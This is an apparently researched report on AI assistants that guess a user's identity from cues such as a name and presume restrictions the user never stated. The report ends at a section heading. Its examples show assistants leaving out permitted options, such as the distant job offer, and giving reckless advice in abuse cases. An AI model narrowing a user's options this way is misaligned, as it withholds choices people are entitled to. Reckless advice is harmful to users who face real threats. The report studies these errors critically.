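# When AI systems presume that a user is restricted because of gender, religion, nationality or culture

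## What does it mean for an AI system to presume that a user is restricted?

An AI system presumes that a user is restricted when it assumes, from the user's apparent gender, religion, nationality or culture, that they live under restrictions, and then leaves out options that are in fact open to them. This sometimes happens when people ask AI assistants for advice about jobs, money or family. Good advice depends on who is asking, but a short message contains little information about the user, so the assistant may guess from a name, a dialect or the topic.

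Suppose a user has two job offers, a better-paid one in another city and one near home. She asks how to choose between them and signs the message "Fatima". An assistant might advise her to seek her family's permission before going any further, then explain how to make the most of the job near home, without mentioning the distant job again. Fatima has not mentioned a family, a religion or a country. Her only stated circumstances (facts she has given about her own situation) are that she has two offers, that they differ in pay, and that one would mean moving.

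The assistant in this example runs on a language model. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further, partly on human ratings, until it answers questions helpfully. Nobody writes a rule into it about women called Fatima, but if a name often appears near certain foods, clothes or family stories in the training text, the model becomes more likely to produce those things after that name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, trace name stereotypes partly to such co-occurrence. The training text may not be the only cause. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran audits of career advice (experiments that send a model the same request many times and change one detail, such as the user's name). They could not tell whether the differences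 they found came from the text, the later training or the standing instructions that a company places before a conversation.

### From a name to a missing option

In this report, a restriction is anything that makes an option unavailable to a particular person or hard for them to take, such as a law, a family's prohibition, a threat or a duty of care. An option set is the range of things that a person can realistically do, or that an adviser presents as open to them. Fatima's own option set may well contain both jobs, but the reply presents only one. Four steps lead from her signature to that result.

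1. The model picks up an identity cue, meaning anything in the conversation that states the user's gender, religion, nationality or culture or gives grounds for guessing it. Here the cue is the signature.
2. The model guesses an identity, say a Muslim woman from a conservative family.
3. The model attaches a restriction to that identity: women like this need consent before they move away. Because Fatima has said nothing of the kind, this is a presumed restriction.
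4. The option set shrinks, and the distant job drops out.

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) names part of this chain. Implicit personalization occurs when a model infers a user's background from the way a question is written and fits the answer to it. The paper opens with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, so the answer is brown; "colour" would suggest a British user and a black and white ball. In the paper's causal diagram, one path runs from the question through its plain meaning to the answer, and another runs through the inferred background. The diagram has no separate step for a restriction. Fatima's case needs one, because the football answer and the presuming reply both go from cue to identity to tailored answer, and the problem in her case is the restriction the model attaches to the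 identity.

Each step can go wrong while the others work. The cue may not belong to the user at all: Fatima might be the sister whose cover letter the user has pasted in. Names also reach a model without anyone signing a message, since assistants with a memory feature store them, and Pawar and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that the user's name is the most common single memory. A cue can even change the advice with no visible guess about identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models requests for medical, salary and legal advice, some of them rewritten in African American Vernacular English, and separately asked the models to guess the user's race. One model, OLMo 2, never guessed from the dialect that the user was Black. Its answers nonetheless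 shifted with dialect more than those of the other two. (What a model answers about a user's race is only indirect evidence of what goes on inside it, as Tonneau and colleagues point out. And the shifts were in yes-or-no answers and salary figures, so they say nothing directly about restrictions.)

The system's guess about a user's background can be wrong. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), which builds tests for bias, includes "Fatima Hussain" in its list of names that signal a Muslim woman. The full name is a reasonable signal, but partly because of the surname, since Fátima is also a familiar name among Portuguese and Brazilian Catholics, after the shrine. When a name is used in several countries, models tend to choose the dominant one. When Pawar and colleagues asked for a single best guess, the models chose another country for 92.5% of the Canadian names,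 although they had listed Canada as a possible origin.

A system can also guess a user's identity correctly and still be wrong to presume that the user is restricted. The evidence here comes from generated text, in which models link identity to restriction. In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) had an older multilingual model, mT0-xxl, write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies for Hindu and Muslim men and women in ten South Asian languages. Words such as "clean", "chore" and "housewife" were characteristic of the women's to-do lists, and "isolate" was characteristic of the stories about single Muslim mothers. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) prints, as a representative response, a debate in which GPT-4o has an Arab expert say that women who defy tradition bring shame on their families. Neither result concerns advice, and in both cases the request named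 the group, so the model did not have to guess it. The results still make it plausible that models also associate "Muslim woman" or "Arab" with family control when they advise someone.

The final step does not always happen. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) planted hints about a user's country in a conversation, such as the name of a French shop, and then asked for a temperature, a price or a distance. With two hints, the best models of each family almost always named the country correctly, but they still often answered in the wrong units. Telling the models to work out the user's background first largely fixed this. That helps with units, but the same instruction might also make models more likely to presume a restriction from a guessed identity, which Miao and colleagues did not test.

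When a model leaves out options because it presumes a restriction, its advice can be poor even if it guessed the user's identity correctly. Fatima may be a Muslim woman, as the model guessed, whose parents would help her move. The reply is then a case of over-attribution, because it narrows the advice to fit a restriction she does not face. If her father does object, the model has guessed both her identity and the restriction correctly, but the reply is still poor advice. She may want to persuade him, to go anyway, or to know how much money and what prospects she would give up by staying, and a reply that drops the job from the comparison gives her little help with any of these.

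A reader can identify a presumed restriction from the transcript by checking whether the user ever mentioned one. Over-attribution also depends on facts about Fatima's life that the transcript does not contain. An audit with invented users can therefore show that a model presumed a restriction, but it can show that the presumption was false only if the experimenters set the user's circumstances beforehand. None of the experiments above traced every step from a user's name to the model leaving out an option.

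### Restrictions and wishes

A different reply might have told Fatima that she will probably be happier near home. That reply would presume a wish, which concerns what she wants, while a presumed restriction concerns what she can do. Fatima could refute the presumed wish by saying "I'd love to move" and the presumed restriction by saying "nobody can stop me." An AI system that presumes a wish tends to rank the distant job lower, while one that presumes a restriction tends to leave the job out or make it depend on someone else's consent.

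Born and colleagues provide the clearest case of presumed wishes. The models they tested gave women and men with identical qualifications different priorities for a job negotiation, with remote work and parental leave higher for women and relocation assistance higher for men, although the requests contained nothing about family or preferences. In the larger of the two experiments, the models had to rank a fixed list of 25 terms, so they could move an option but not omit it. Even in this case, the ranking doesn't show whether the models presumed a wish or a restriction. Parental leave may rank higher because a model presumes that a woman wants it, or because it presumes that she will be restricted by a duty to care for a child.

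A formal treatment of the distinction comes from work on robots that learn what people value by watching them choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, start from a standard model of choice. In its simplest form, the probability that a person picks option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

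$\theta$ stands for the person's wishes, $r_\theta(c)$ for how much they value option $c$ given those wishes, $\beta$ for how reliably they pick what they value most, and $C$ for the set of options they could have chosen. The formula represents wishes and options separately.

Suppose a woman accepts the job near home, and $\beta$ is 1. If both jobs were open to her, she would choose the near one with probability 0.73 if she valued it more by one unit, and with probability 0.27 if she valued the distant one more by one unit. Her choice is then decent evidence, at odds of about 2.7 to 1, that she preferred to stay. If only the near job was open to her, she takes it with probability 1 whatever she wants, so her choice is no evidence of what she wants. An observer who is wrong about $C$ can therefore be misled about $\theta$. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper picks expensive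 peanuts in a flashy packet because the shopper noticed no others, and a robot concludes that the shopper likes flashy packets and high prices. They found that some kinds of mistake about the options did no harm on average, but in the worst case the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth.

The experiments used simulated robots in small grid worlds, but the same confusion could plausibly reach language models through their training text. If many women stayed near home because they had to, text about their lives will describe many women staying near home. A model can wrongly infer from this that women want to stay near home. It can also infer that women are restricted, and apply that to a woman who isn't.

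### Refusals and welcome tailoring

Presuming that a user is restricted is different from refusing to answer. If an assistant declines to discuss the job offers, Fatima knows that she has no answer and can ask elsewhere. A presuming reply looks complete, so she may not think to ask anyone else. Born and colleagues similarly write that each recommendation in negotiation advice is plausible by itself, and that a user rarely sees what the model would have told someone else.

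Tailoring an answer to someone's identity is not always an error. Few people would mind getting a temperature in the units they grew up with, and a wrong guess about units is easy to notice and correct. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that suggesting sushi to a user named Takashi can feel welcoming, but warn that the same habit reduces people to a stereotype. Jin and colleagues propose three questions for judging such cases. Does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one? Does using the person's background for this purpose break a law, for instance on privacy or discrimination? Have people agreed to the practice, and do users know about it? The reply that presumes Fatima is restricted does badly on the first and third questions, because it leaves out the better-paid job on the basis of her name alone, and she can't tell from the reply that her name affected it.

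Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, set a stricter standard. When users state their demographic traits, the model should retain that information. When they do not, it should represent them more neutrally, even if what they write fits a stereotype. This would rule out the presuming reply when it rests on a guess about the user's identity. It would not help Fatima if she had written that she is Muslim, because the model could still presume a restriction from the identity she stated.

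### Why consider social restrictions at all

Many people are restricted by social norms as well as by law, so assistants can't solve the problem simply by advising everyone as if they were free. Setman and Kelly (2020) describe norms as social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community, and people enforce them whether or not they are written down. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people follow a norm partly because they expect others to, which makes it hard for one person to break it alone. If relatives or neighbours would punish a woman for moving away, by cutting off her allowance or with violence, a comparison of two jobs should include that penalty. Leaving it out is recklessness, the opposite error to presuming that someone is restricted. Reckless advice treats a restricted person as unrestricted,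 so following it may harm her.

Some researchers want assistants to pick up more of what users leave unsaid. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that everyday help, such as planning a wedding, often depends on unstated cultural constraints, and that an assistant which misses them gives fluent but socially inappropriate advice. They test this with simulated users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions, whose taboos are hidden from the assistant. In one dialogue, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel, and one hidden constraint concerns burning incense indoors. The assistant overlooks the fire risk until he says that he is bringing incense and an altar. Since he has mentioned them himself, the assistant can then help him raise the matter with the hotel without presuming anything about Chinese fathers.

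Other tests reward replies that fit the user's group. *LUCid* (2026), a benchmark for personalization, has a second model judge whether a reply suits a user of a given religion. The judge must check the reply against common religious expectations, including those about family roles, and mark it as a mismatch if it conflicts meaningfully with the religion's likely norms. A judge following these instructions could pass the reply that presumes Fatima is restricted and fail one that treats the move as her own decision, whatever her family thinks.

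## How does this error differ from recklessness?

Suppose Fatima adds to her message that her father has threatened to hurt her if she moves, and the assistant replies that the distant job pays better and that she should simply go. This error is recklessness, because the advice ignores the threat and she may come to harm if she follows it. It is not over-attribution, because the assistant included both jobs in the comparison this time.

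Advice can be reckless even when the user doesn't mention the restriction. If her father is dangerous, for example, he is just as dangerous when she leaves him out of her message. But an assistant that hasn't been told about him has less chance of avoiding the mistake, and nobody can spot it from the transcript alone.

Presuming a restriction and being reckless are separate errors. Some replies avoid both, and a reply can also presume a restriction and still be reckless. An assistant can therefore sometimes protect more of the users who face restrictions without narrowing the advice it gives to more users who are free.

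### When the user has mentioned a threat

The clearest evidence of recklessness towards a stated threat comes from advice to people with abusive partners. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The questions came from Reddit, Quora and earlier research on survivors, and were about partners who track phones, hijack accounts or plant cameras. GPT-4o's prompt stated that the user was a victim of partner abuse and asked for solutions that put her safety first, but experts judged that 54% of its replies could endanger the user. The other three systems did worse, up to 74% for Aimee.

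Much of the dangerous advice would have been fine for someone else. Securing the home wifi is usually sensible, but the models also recommended it when the abuser evidently lived there. The experts noted 80 times that a reply didn't warn that making changes could lead the abuser to escalate, and 88 times that it didn't warn against alerting the abuser.

By that standard, the presuming reply to Fatima's original message could also be reckless, because asking a violent father for permission would reveal her plan to leave.

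The models in that experiment are old, and each gave only one reply, but later tests still find the problem. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) used 2,797 questions drawn from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, and found that general-purpose models and survivor chatbots can omit the risk of escalation. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, found potentially problematic or harmful advice in one in ten responses from leading models, often because the models did not account for context. The questions and scoring differ too much for these figures to show a trend. All three works measured unsafe or missing advice, not presumed restrictions.

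An older study shows how much one sentence from the user can change ChatGPT's advice. In *The Colorful Future of LLMs*, Lissak, Calderon and colleagues (2024) describe testing ChatGPT in July 2023 with messages written as if by queer teenagers. In one, a 16-year-old lesbian wanted to come out to her older brother. ChatGPT suggested finding a quiet setting and being honest and direct, and wished her luck. The researchers then added that the brother hated gay people and wanted to kill them. This time ChatGPT put her safety first, warning that it might not be safe to tell him and suggesting that she turn to people she trusted. Lissak and colleagues consider the second reply satisfactory but fault ChatGPT for giving the first without asking about the brother.

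The researchers' criticism of another reply is harder to accept. A teenage girl tells ChatGPT that she is attracted to women and is ultra-Orthodox, and ChatGPT suggests that she talk to a trusted rabbi, counsellor or religious leader with experience of the subject. The researchers call this potentially harmful, because a rabbi in her community might recommend conversion therapy. That risk is serious, but the girl has not described her own rabbi, and a model that stopped mentioning rabbis to ultra-Orthodox users would fail to direct girls with kind rabbis to a source of help. In this case, using knowledge about a group to prevent recklessness would lead to over-attribution. The model could avoid both errors by asking the girl what her rabbi is like.

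A third case differs because the restriction is a law. A 15-year-old boy who says he is from Afghanistan asks ChatGPT whether to tell his school friends about his sexuality. ChatGPT suggests confiding in a close friend, without mentioning that Afghanistan has a death penalty for gay people. Because the law covers everyone in the country, ChatGPT could have mentioned it without guessing anything about the boy's family. It only needed to establish whether he still lived there.

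Lissak and colleagues also had three queer evaluators rate replies to 80 Reddit posts by young people. On a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT scored 0.86 for safety but only 0.31 for taking the writer's personal and cultural circumstances into account. A longer prompt, whose many instructions included asking about family and background, raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.40. The most popular human comments scored lower on both measures, at 0.55 and 0.11, so people show this kind of recklessness too.

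### How safe the same advice is for different people

Users often leave their circumstances out of their questions. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much that matters for advice on health and money. They used a model to distil questions from Reddit posts and kept 48 that anyone might ask, such as how to tell whether a house is too expensive. Separately, people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each by 14 factors, including income, debt, health, family situation, gender and religion.

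GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without a user profile. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The answers were the same in both ratings, and only the information given to o3 changed.

The average ratings for a generic user were between 4.6 and 5.1, depending on the model and the topic. They rose to between 5.1 and 5.8 for low-vulnerability clients and fell to between 4.0 and 4.9 for medium-vulnerability clients. Ratings for high-vulnerability clients were between 2.8 and 3.2, about two points below the generic rating.

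The drop is believable, but its size is less so. The instructions allowed the judge to score highly vulnerable clients one point lower and clients with strong resources one point higher, so the scoring rules may account for up to half of the drop. The judge also had to consider what additional barriers each client faced because of identity or culture, which could lead it to presume restrictions of its own. No human experts checked the ratings.

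Kempermann and colleagues describe two cases in detail. In one, Aisha, an invented 17-year-old in Detroit who has recently regained weight after anorexia, asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model recommended eating a bit less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every two weeks. That is ordinary advice for most people, but it could trigger a relapse for Aisha. The answer ended by advising anyone with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but Aisha would already have read detailed instructions for restricting her food.

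The other client, James, is a single father who earns $18,000 a year from gig work, with no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt. When he asked what to do with a small inheritance, the model suggested putting it in a savings account while he thought about it. Kempermann and colleagues call this damaging, because his card charges over 20% interest and the account would pay about 4%. But at those rates a month's delay would cost him roughly $50, and the next step in the answer was to pay off high-interest debt. His case is a much weaker example of recklessness than Aisha's. Neither case involves a restriction that a model might presume from gender or religion, and the study measured safety, not presumed restrictions.

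A second experiment tested whether users could solve the problem by disclosing more. The researchers added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to the question. For highly vulnerable clients, five facts cut the gap between the generic and the personal rating from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 on money, and from about two points to between 1.3 and 1.4 on health. *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of advice to students, also found a partial improvement. Safety scores rose in all 15 risk domains when models received a student's profile, but no model reached a perfect score in any domain.

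To decide which facts to add, Kempermann and colleagues had professionals rank the 14 factors by their relevance to safe advice. Income, debt and savings were the top three for every money topic. Health, family situation and age were in the top five for every health topic. Gender was in the top five for only two of the eight topics (diet and family caregiving), and religion and ethnicity were in the top five for none. The professionals all lived in the United States and agreed poorly on some topics, and their ranking might look different for a question about leaving home against a father's wishes. Still, even with safety as the only concern, they mostly wanted to know about the client's circumstances and seldom about identity.

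In real use, the person has often supplied those circumstances already. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They built a profile of each user from earlier conversations, using what the user had written, and had a judge model rate 5,657 health conversations with and without the profile, on the same seven-point scale. About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk on their own became high-risk when the judge had the profile. Between 5.6% and 9.9% of the high-risk ones became low-risk, typically because the profile showed that the hazard did not apply to that user.

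Facts about a person can therefore correct a judgment in either direction, which making a system more or less cautious overall cannot do. It is harder to interpret why more corrections went one way than the other. The rating scale covers the likelihood of harm, its severity and the safeguards in the answer, but not the options the answer left out. The reply that steers Fatima towards the job near home could therefore score very well.

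### Weighing one loss against the other

A simple model puts both losses on the same footing. Consider a user who has not mentioned any restriction, and let

- $p$ be the chance that a certain restriction holds for her,
- $R$ be the loss from unguarded advice (advice that ignores the restriction) if it does hold,
- $O$ be the loss from narrowed advice if it does not.

Unguarded advice does harm only when the restriction holds, so its expected loss is $pR$. Narrowed advice, in this simple version, does harm only when the restriction does not hold, so its expected loss is $(1-p)O$. Narrowing is the better of the two when

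$$pR > (1-p)O, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{O}{O+R}$$

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 users send the same message. Ten are restricted, meaning they would face violence or ruin if they moved, and ninety are free, so $p$ is 0.1. Let $R$, the harm unguarded advice does to each restricted user, be 20, and let $O$, the harm narrowed advice does to each free user, be 5. Unguarded advice then does 200 units of harm in total, or 2.0 per user, while narrowed advice does 450, or 4.5 per user. Narrowing does more than twice as much harm, and it would do less only if more than 20% of the users were restricted.

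If the harm to a restricted user is ten times worse, so that $R$ is 200, unguarded advice does an average harm of 20 per user, while narrowed advice still does 4.5. The threshold for narrowing falls from 20% to about 2.4%, although ninety out of a hundred users are still free to move. Fear of recklessness can therefore produce over-attribution, because an assistant designed to avoid the worst outcome may narrow its advice to everyone in a group even when each member is very unlikely to be restricted.

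The result changes if the system gives conditional advice, which keeps both jobs in the comparison and adds what to do if someone might try to stop her. Suppose the extra text causes every user a loss of 0.3 in time and irritation, and prevents nine tenths of the harm to restricted users. The expected loss from conditional advice is then $0.3 + 0.1pR$.

| Reply | Expected loss per user, R = 20 | Expected loss per user, R = 200 |
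|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Narrowed | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Conditional advice is better than both alternatives in each column, so recklessness and over-attribution are not two ends of one scale on which a developer must find the best point. In the milder case, an assistant that gave half its users unguarded advice and the other half narrowed advice would lose 3.25 per user, and no other mixture would get below 2.0. Conditional advice gets to 0.5 because it covers both restricted and free users, and each user picks out the part that applies to her, so the assistant doesn't have to know who is restricted.

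### Where the model could go wrong

The assumption that conditional advice prevents nine tenths of the harm matters most. The answer Aisha received was conditional, with a caveat for people with a history of disordered eating, but the judge still considered it unsafe for her. When $R$ is 20, conditional advice remains the best choice as long as it prevents more than about 15% of the harm. When $R$ is 200, it beats narrowing only if it prevents at least roughly 80%. If it prevented half, the loss would be 10.3 per user, more than double the loss from narrowing. The case for conditional advice is therefore weakest when the danger is most serious, and a closing caveat is probably not enough in those cases. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* recommends guidance in stages for abuse cases, and *HelpBench* leaves open when a model should first ask for missing facts.

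The value of 0.3 for the burden a warning puts on each user is also a guess. Prakash and colleagues surveyed 114 survivors about the models' replies, and some found them "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow. Every added condition makes a reply longer. With $R$ at 20, a warning does enough good to outweigh that burden only if the restriction holds for more than about one user in sixty. This calculation therefore supports mentioning restrictions that are either fairly common or very dangerous, but not attaching a passage about violent fathers to every question about a job. It leaves open how to estimate $p$ for a particular user and whether using group averages would be fair.

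The simple version understates the harm of narrowed advice, because it assumes that such advice does no harm to a user who really is restricted. Fatima's father may be dangerous whether or not she moves, in which case staying near home keeps her within his reach. If narrowed advice causes each restricted user a loss of 20, its expected loss rises from 4.5 to 6.5 per user. Once Fatima has mentioned the threat, $p$ is close to 1 and unguarded advice is clearly the worst choice, but that does not necessarily mean the assistant should drop the distant job. She may want to take it and need help to leave safely.

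Finally, no one suffers the average loss, because unguarded advice harms the ten restricted users and narrowed advice harms the ninety free ones. Someone who thinks that preventing grave harm to a few people matters more than sparing many people a smaller loss can reasonably accept more narrowing than the totals support. But that view doesn't justify narrowing where conditional advice would protect the ten nearly as well.

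The developer's losses differ from its users'. A user who is attacked after following an assistant's advice may complain, sue or go to the press, but one who misses a better job probably won't. Suppose a developer counts $R$ in full but counts the smaller losses, $O$ and the 0.3, at a tenth of their size. If $R$ is 20, the developer loses 2.0 from unguarded advice and 0.45 from narrowed advice, so it will choose to narrow if those are the only options, although narrowing is worse for its users. Conditional advice is best for both, and the developer loses only 0.23 from it. If $R$ is 200, conditional advice is still better for users than narrowed advice, but the developer loses 2.03 from it and only 0.45 from narrowed advice. A developer with these incentives would therefore over-attribute most in the situations that look most dangerous, even without any prejudice about its users.

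### Why users rarely report a missing option

People are also more likely to discover the reckless error. If an assistant tells Fatima to go and her father attacks her, she knows something went wrong and may connect it with the advice. If the assistant narrows its advice and she stays, nothing happens that would prompt a complaint. She listed both jobs herself, so she might notice that the answer leaves one out. But a user who asks an open question, such as what to do after a degree, has no list to check the answer against.

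Reckless advice can go undetected too because, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out, failures in health advice happen in private conversations that clinicians, family members and regulators cannot see. But even a small difference in reporting can mislead a developer. In the example of 100 users, with $R$ at 20, suppose that half of those harmed by reckless advice report it, while only one in a hundred of those given narrowed advice ever notices (these figures are also invented). Unguarded advice then produces five reports and narrowed advice about one. A developer who counted reports would conclude that unguarded advice was worse, although narrowed advice did more than twice the damage.

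Machine learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which the available data contain outcomes for only some of the possible decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer learns how well a candidate performs only by hiring them. If the employer rejects a good candidate, no record of the mistake exists. Similarly, an assistant that never suggests the distant job to women like Fatima produces no cases in which such a woman took the job and did well.

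*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models rational, unprejudiced firms that learn from past hires how to judge a candidate's skill. Majority and minority workers are equally able on average, but by chance the early data may make minority workers seem less skilled than they are. Firms then hire majority workers, so they collect no further data about the minority, and the mistake can last indefinitely.

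The firms in that model stop hiring from the minority altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that merely choosing an option less often after bad results is enough to cause a bias. Suppose a learner tries an option twice, and its true average payoff is zero. If the two results average +1, the learner tries it ten more times, and the expected overall average falls to about +0.17. If they average −1, the learner tries it only once more, and the expected average is still about −0.67. The later trials correct most of an overestimate but leave most of an underestimate in place. With normally distributed payoffs whose standard deviation is 1, about 59% of such learners end up underrating the option. The bias fades only as the number of trials grows.

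After a few bad outcomes early on, an assistant could suggest moving away less often to women with Muslim names, and would then have too little evidence to correct the mistake. This is an analogy, because Denrell studied abstract learners, the hiring models concern firms, and an AI assistant does not normally update itself after each conversation. The loop would have to occur when developers retrain a model on users' ratings and past chats, and none of this work tested whether it does. The analogy still casts doubt on one defence of narrowed advice, that users would have complained if it were wrong.

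Correcting for the missing outcomes afterwards is difficult. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard statistical corrections often fail, even when the data include everything the original decision-makers knew. They propose drawing on cases in which human experts decide consistently. But if career advisers have consistently steered certain women towards jobs near home, they may simply share the presumption that those women are restricted. The method of Prakash and colleagues looks more promising. Their experts also checked each reply for completeness against guidance from organisations that support survivors, so they could identify useful steps the models had left out. A similar check could reveal missing options in career or family advice without waiting for a user to complain.

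Another remedy is to keep trying the neglected option. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a review of economic work, describes two ways to get firms to do this: a subsidy for exploring, and a temporary rule that every firm must interview at least one minority finalist for each opening. Both can reduce discrimination that comes from a lack of data. Exploring is expensive for an employer because it may mean hiring the wrong person. An assistant can explore by mentioning the distant job alongside a condition, which takes only a sentence or two. Fatima can then answer that nobody would stop her, or that her father would.

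## How do models guess who a user is, and does a plain statement correct the guess?

Fatima can tell the assistant that nobody would stop her from moving, but this helps only if it outweighs what the model has already guessed about her. The guess is hard to see because implicit personalization happens inside the model, so researchers have looked for it in the model's internal numbers as well as in its replies. They have mostly studied guesses about identity and changes in recommendations, not the restrictions a model may attach to an identity.

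### Four ways to detect a guess

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them through three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. A simulated user says hello, then spends six rounds asking for advice or recommendations about food, drinks, hobbies or being teased for a character trait. Some conversations keep to neutral topics, such as bread or watching films. Others draw on a list of 404 items stereotypically linked to some group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. Most of these items came from social science articles. The user either states an age group, gender, race or income level at the start or says nothing about it. In some conversations the topics clash with the statement, as when a user who says he is a man talks about designing clothes.

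The researchers checked each model's guess with two internal measures and two kinds of question. The first internal measure is a linear probe. At each layer of its computation, a language model represents the conversation as a long list of numbers, $h$. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on such lists. It has a set of weights $w_g$ for each group $g$, and it computes a score by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results:

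$$s_g = w_g \cdot h + b_g$$

Here $b_g$ is a constant, and the probe's reading is the group with the highest score. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on users' introductions, with an extra "no information" class for introductions that state no identity. To take a reading, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" and applied the probe to the resulting numbers.

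The second internal measure, surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word. In base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. If "Asian" has a lower surprisal than "Black", "Hispanic" or "white" at the end of the unfinished sentence, it is the most likely of the four to come next.

The direct question was "What is my race?" or the equivalent for another trait. The indirect questions were requests in which the trait matters, such as one for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture. The researchers then counted how often the answers named each group.

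### Hobbies against a stated identity

When users said nothing about themselves, stereotyped topics could greatly change a model's guess about who they were. Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

Asking a model what it has assumed about a user is a poor way to find out. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had talked about stereotypically Asian things asked for the festival story, Llama filled it with Korean street food and K-pop.

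Stating an identity helped. With neutral topics, Llama's probe still matched the user's statement in over 90% of conversations after six rounds, although OLMo's match rate for age had fallen to 67%. The statement was less reliable when the topics were stereotypically associated with a different group. In those conversations, Llama's probe assigned a gender other than the stated one up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's probe did worse for several groups, including white users and non-binary users. For these groups, it chose the stereotyped identity in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated one in only 24% to 39%. The conflict also affected Gemma's answers to indirect questions, which named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often.

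These percentages probably don't carry over to real users. A probe can find information about a group in a model even if the model doesn't use it. These probes were also trained on short introductions, and even in neutral conversations their readings of Gemma became more random as the conversation went on. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar probe on real chats with three models of about the same size, comparing its readings with the models' own multiple-choice answers about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.98 or 0.99 on artificial cues but only about 0.4 on real chats, while probes trained on real chats scored about 0.7. The traits tested included gender, income, mood and intentions, but not race. Neplenbroek and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that stereotyped topics can override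 a user's statement than of how often this happens.

### Steering the guess

The weights that read a guess can also change it. Neplenbroek and colleagues multiplied the probe's weights for a chosen group by a factor $N$ and added them to the model's internal numbers at ten of its layers:

$$h' = h + N w_g$$

This always raises the probe's score for the group, by $N \lVert w_g \rVert^2$, so a higher score would not be evidence of anything. The researchers checked surprisal and the model's answers instead.

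Steering towards the user's stated identity gave that group the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups, despite the clashing topics. The models also named the group more often in their answers. If $N$ was too large, though, the answer consisted only of the group's name.

Steering towards "no information" largely failed. It made the stereotyped group less likely for some traits, as measured by surprisal, but the model named that group even more often than before when answering indirect questions. One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from bare greetings. The direction it found may represent greetings, and adding that to a conversation about miso soup does not remove the cue that the soup provides.

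This failure matters because people rarely tell an assistant their gender. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users. About a third contained personal information, most often about work, study, habits or mood. Gender was the main disclosure in only about one message in a thousand. A remedy that relies on users stating their identity doesn't help those who don't state it, and users shouldn't have to announce their religion or gender to stop a model from guessing it.

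Removing the effect of a cue may work better than adding "no information". Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about race, gender or age, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and ended each by asking for five films. They subtracted the internal numbers for the neutral conversation from those for the hinted one. For the hints that changed the recommendations most, the size of this difference also tracked how far the films changed, with correlations of up to 0.87. If $\hat{d}$ is the direction of the difference, scaled to length 1, they could then delete that component while the model wrote its answer:

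$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

In the three models where they tried this, the method reduced the influence of the hints at least as well as an instruction to ignore demographics, and that instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. The result is encouraging for users who state nothing about themselves, but a developer has to know which hints to remove. Removing the effect of one trait without disturbing another worked only for some models and traits. The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and film recommendations concern presumed tastes rather than restrictions.

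### Recommendations that follow race

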